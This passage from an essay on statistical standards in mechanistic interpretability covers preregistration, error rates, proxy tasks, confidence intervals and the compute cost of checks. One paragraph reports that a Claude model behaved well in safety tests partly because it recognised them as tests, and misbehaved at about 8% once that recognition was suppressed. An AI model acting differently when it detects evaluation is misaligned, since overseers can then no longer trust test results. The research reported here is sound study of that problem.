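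Of these proposals, only this one's demonstration produced error rates for a claim about mechanism. However, the 97.8% would fall if the mechanism were rarer. Assuming half of these 300 models had it, only about 70% of the rule's flags would be correct in a population where 5% did. Authors should therefore report specificity as well. The procedure also needs fresh models, so it does not suit a claim about one large language model.

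*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, ACL 2026) proposes a public platform rather than a fixed test. Researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms of a paper there at any time, and turn the useful lessons into guidelines. Authors would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. If someone later refuted an assumption, anyone following the claim would get a warning.

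Lan and colleagues' main example is two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performs the same task. A third paper showed that both were partly right but had used methods whose results could not be compared. Error rates alone would not have resolved this, since each study could have had a low error rate for its own question. Lan and colleagues also cite successful reporting standards in biology and medicine, but they have not tested their platform.

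In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) likewise would rather researchers revisit a set of questions than follow a fixed checklist. In one of their examples, briefly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song immediately, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. An experimenter who only silenced the region could measure the effect precisely and still misjudge what the region does.

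### Registering predictions

*Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI conferences do not require researchers to register predictions in advance and argues that they should. It reports that researchers in other fields find the practice stressful and slow but recommend it overall.

Some interpretability researchers already choose to fix their tests in advance. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of a sparse autoencoder's geometry, set its hypotheses, its decision rule and the smallest effect that would matter before the data were examined. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. It also names in advance results that would refute its claims. Seven of these applied, and two occurred. Readers can see how many predictions failed, which they usually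 can't when authors report only their successes.

A registration is useful only if others can check when it was made. Kadu and colleagues disclose that they committed the plan and results for one of their comparisons to version control together, so nobody can verify which came first.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap experiments make selective reporting worse, because a researcher can try many versions and publish the one that worked. This is its reply to the objection that registration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The argument applies equally to circuit searches, where one set of prompts can yield hundreds of circuits under different settings.

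### The case for exploring first

Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, argue that interpretability researchers are still looking for the right concepts. A test can decide between two hypotheses, but a nineteenth-century physicist testing explanations of the Sun's energy would not have considered nuclear fusion. They also warn that researchers can measure the wrong quantity very rigorously. In their own group's work on a variation of sparse autoencoders, the summary statistics looked promising until people inspected the latents and found the statistics misleading.

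They suggest looking for structure too complex to be noise or an artefact of the instrument, instead of using significance tests. Robert Hooke, for example, could show that he had seen cells through his microscope without calculating a p-value.

This is a good argument against requiring tests at the start of a project, and the main advocates of testing accept it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes work meant to generate hypotheses, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* asks only that authors label exploratory work. The disagreement is about when exploration ends. Olah and Jermyn themselves say that striking structure in a saliency map may come from the photograph, so further argument or experiment is needed. Comparing the map with one from a random network is such an experiment. Once a paper claims that a latent represents a concept or that a circuit performs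 a task, readers will treat the claim as a finding, even if the authors call the project exploratory.

### Better methods and practical tasks

Another view, which is partly right, is that the failures of attribution scores and circuits belong to particular methods, and that better methods will fix them. No statistical correction could get SHAP around the impossibility theorem, but querying the model directly solved the problem. Still, we need error rates to know that a method is better. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, was a response to new methods being compared through improvised evaluations that may not generalise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that many of the proposed fixes, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's flexibility, are statistical.

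Benchmarks don't settle what a method's output means. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg point out that it would be absurd to choose between the mean and the median by scoring both on a benchmark of datasets, because which one to use depends on the question.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend that researchers test their work on a "proxy task", an objective task that stands in for a real goal. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and think they progressed slowly because they measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations. They learned more from testing practical predictions, such as their expectation that probes built on latents would work better on unfamiliar data, which was largely false.

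They also describe a success at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, partly because it detected that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this detection from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

A practical task still needs a null. To attribute that rise to the chosen direction, a researcher has to know what happens after subtracting random directions of the same size. Lan and colleagues, replying to a similar argument, point out that "it works" also needs a definition. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) combines the two approaches. It tests whether interpretability methods can correct language models' mistakes in medical triage, and reports sensitivity and specificity for each model and intervention, with 95% intervals. It concludes that the methods could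 not correct the errors even though the models' internal representations were nearly perfect.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, since Nanda and colleagues count a falsifiable prediction about a model as a proxy task. Their recommended period of free exploration, ideally about two weeks, also ends with a validation step.

### Descriptions and causal claims

Bordt and colleagues treat explanations as descriptive statistics of a function. To judge whether a statistic captures what people want to know, they suggest checking whether independent definitions of it agree. Mathematicians accept the standard definition of computability partly because several independent definitions turned out to be equivalent. Attribution methods give conflicting answers about which input features are important, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

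*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* presents the descriptive view as an alternative to its own causal approach and replies that claims such as "this component implements this step" are about interventions. Bordt and colleagues do not argue against causal claims, so the conflict is small. A descriptive statistic has no false-positive rate until someone uses it to make a decision, so it is reasonable to require an error rate for an auditor's rule for reading SHAP values but not for the values themselves.

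### Effect sizes or verdicts?

Many statisticians would object to making significance tests compulsory anywhere. McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Abandon Statistical Significance*, argue that a threshold encourages people to treat results on either side of it as different in kind. In a study they cite, only six of 30 university statistics teachers recognised that six statements about a p-value were all false. They recommend treating the p-value as a continuous measure and considering it alongside other factors, including the plausibility of the mechanism and the consequences of error.

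They also criticise nulls of exactly zero effect, which enough prompts will reject for almost any component of a network. An interval is more informative. Bugaud reports the 160 successes in 160 trials with a p-value below 10^-71. If the trials were independent, we could instead say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 98%. (Bugaud's calculation allows for dependence between trials, which would lower this bound.)

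However, confidence intervals do not prevent yes-or-no thinking. *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (2020) cites studies in which people read them by checking whether they include zero. *Choosing alpha post hoc* (2024) notes that an interval also requires a choice of error level and can often be derived directly from a test.

Machete (2026) emphasises in *Statistical Significance Revisited* that a stricter threshold has its own drawback. Lowering the significance level from 0.05 to 0.005 would reduce the power of a typical test from 80% to about 50%. Restoring 80% power would take about 70% more data, which is often easy to get from a language model but hard from patients.

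Some decisions in interpretability are yes or no, such as whether to keep an edge in a circuit or which of 30,000 latents to report. For these decisions, an interval for each item does not show how many items on the final list are wrong. Papers could reasonably report effect sizes with intervals routinely, and add error rates whenever they select from many candidates or declare that an explanation has passed a test.

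### What the checks cost

Many checks need little new computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers can resample prompts using saved activations, and that shuffling labels or rotating activations takes at most one forward pass, though a rotation cannot test a linear probe. The costs rise steeply from there:

| Check | New computation | Largest model in the studies described here |
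|---|---|---|
| Resample the prompts | None, if the researcher saved the result for each prompt | Llama 3.2 1B |
| Fit probes to random networks | One pass over the data and one new probe per network | Pythia-160M |
| Certify a faithfulness score | About a hundred to several thousand interventions | GPT-2 Small |
| Train autoencoders on random networks | One autoencoder per network | Pythia-6.9B, without a p-value |
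| Retrain with new seeds | One full training run per seed | BERT, 25 seeds |
| Test a registered prediction on fresh models | Hundreds of training runs | Small Elman networks |

Kadu and colleagues describe a five-step audit for circuits in which only two steps need a graphics processor. These are the patching runs and the additional runs that change two components together or hold one fixed. Researchers have to repeat some of the additional runs in differently composed batches to measure numerical noise.

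All of these models are far smaller than the ones companies now deploy, and Lan and colleagues accept that exhaustive checks require too much computation at that scale. *The price of knowing how a network computes* suggests running a small pilot, which can predict how much testing it would take to certify a claim. Researchers could then register the claim together with a limit on testing, as in clinical trials. Some claims would remain undecided at that limit, and halving their share would take four times as much testing.
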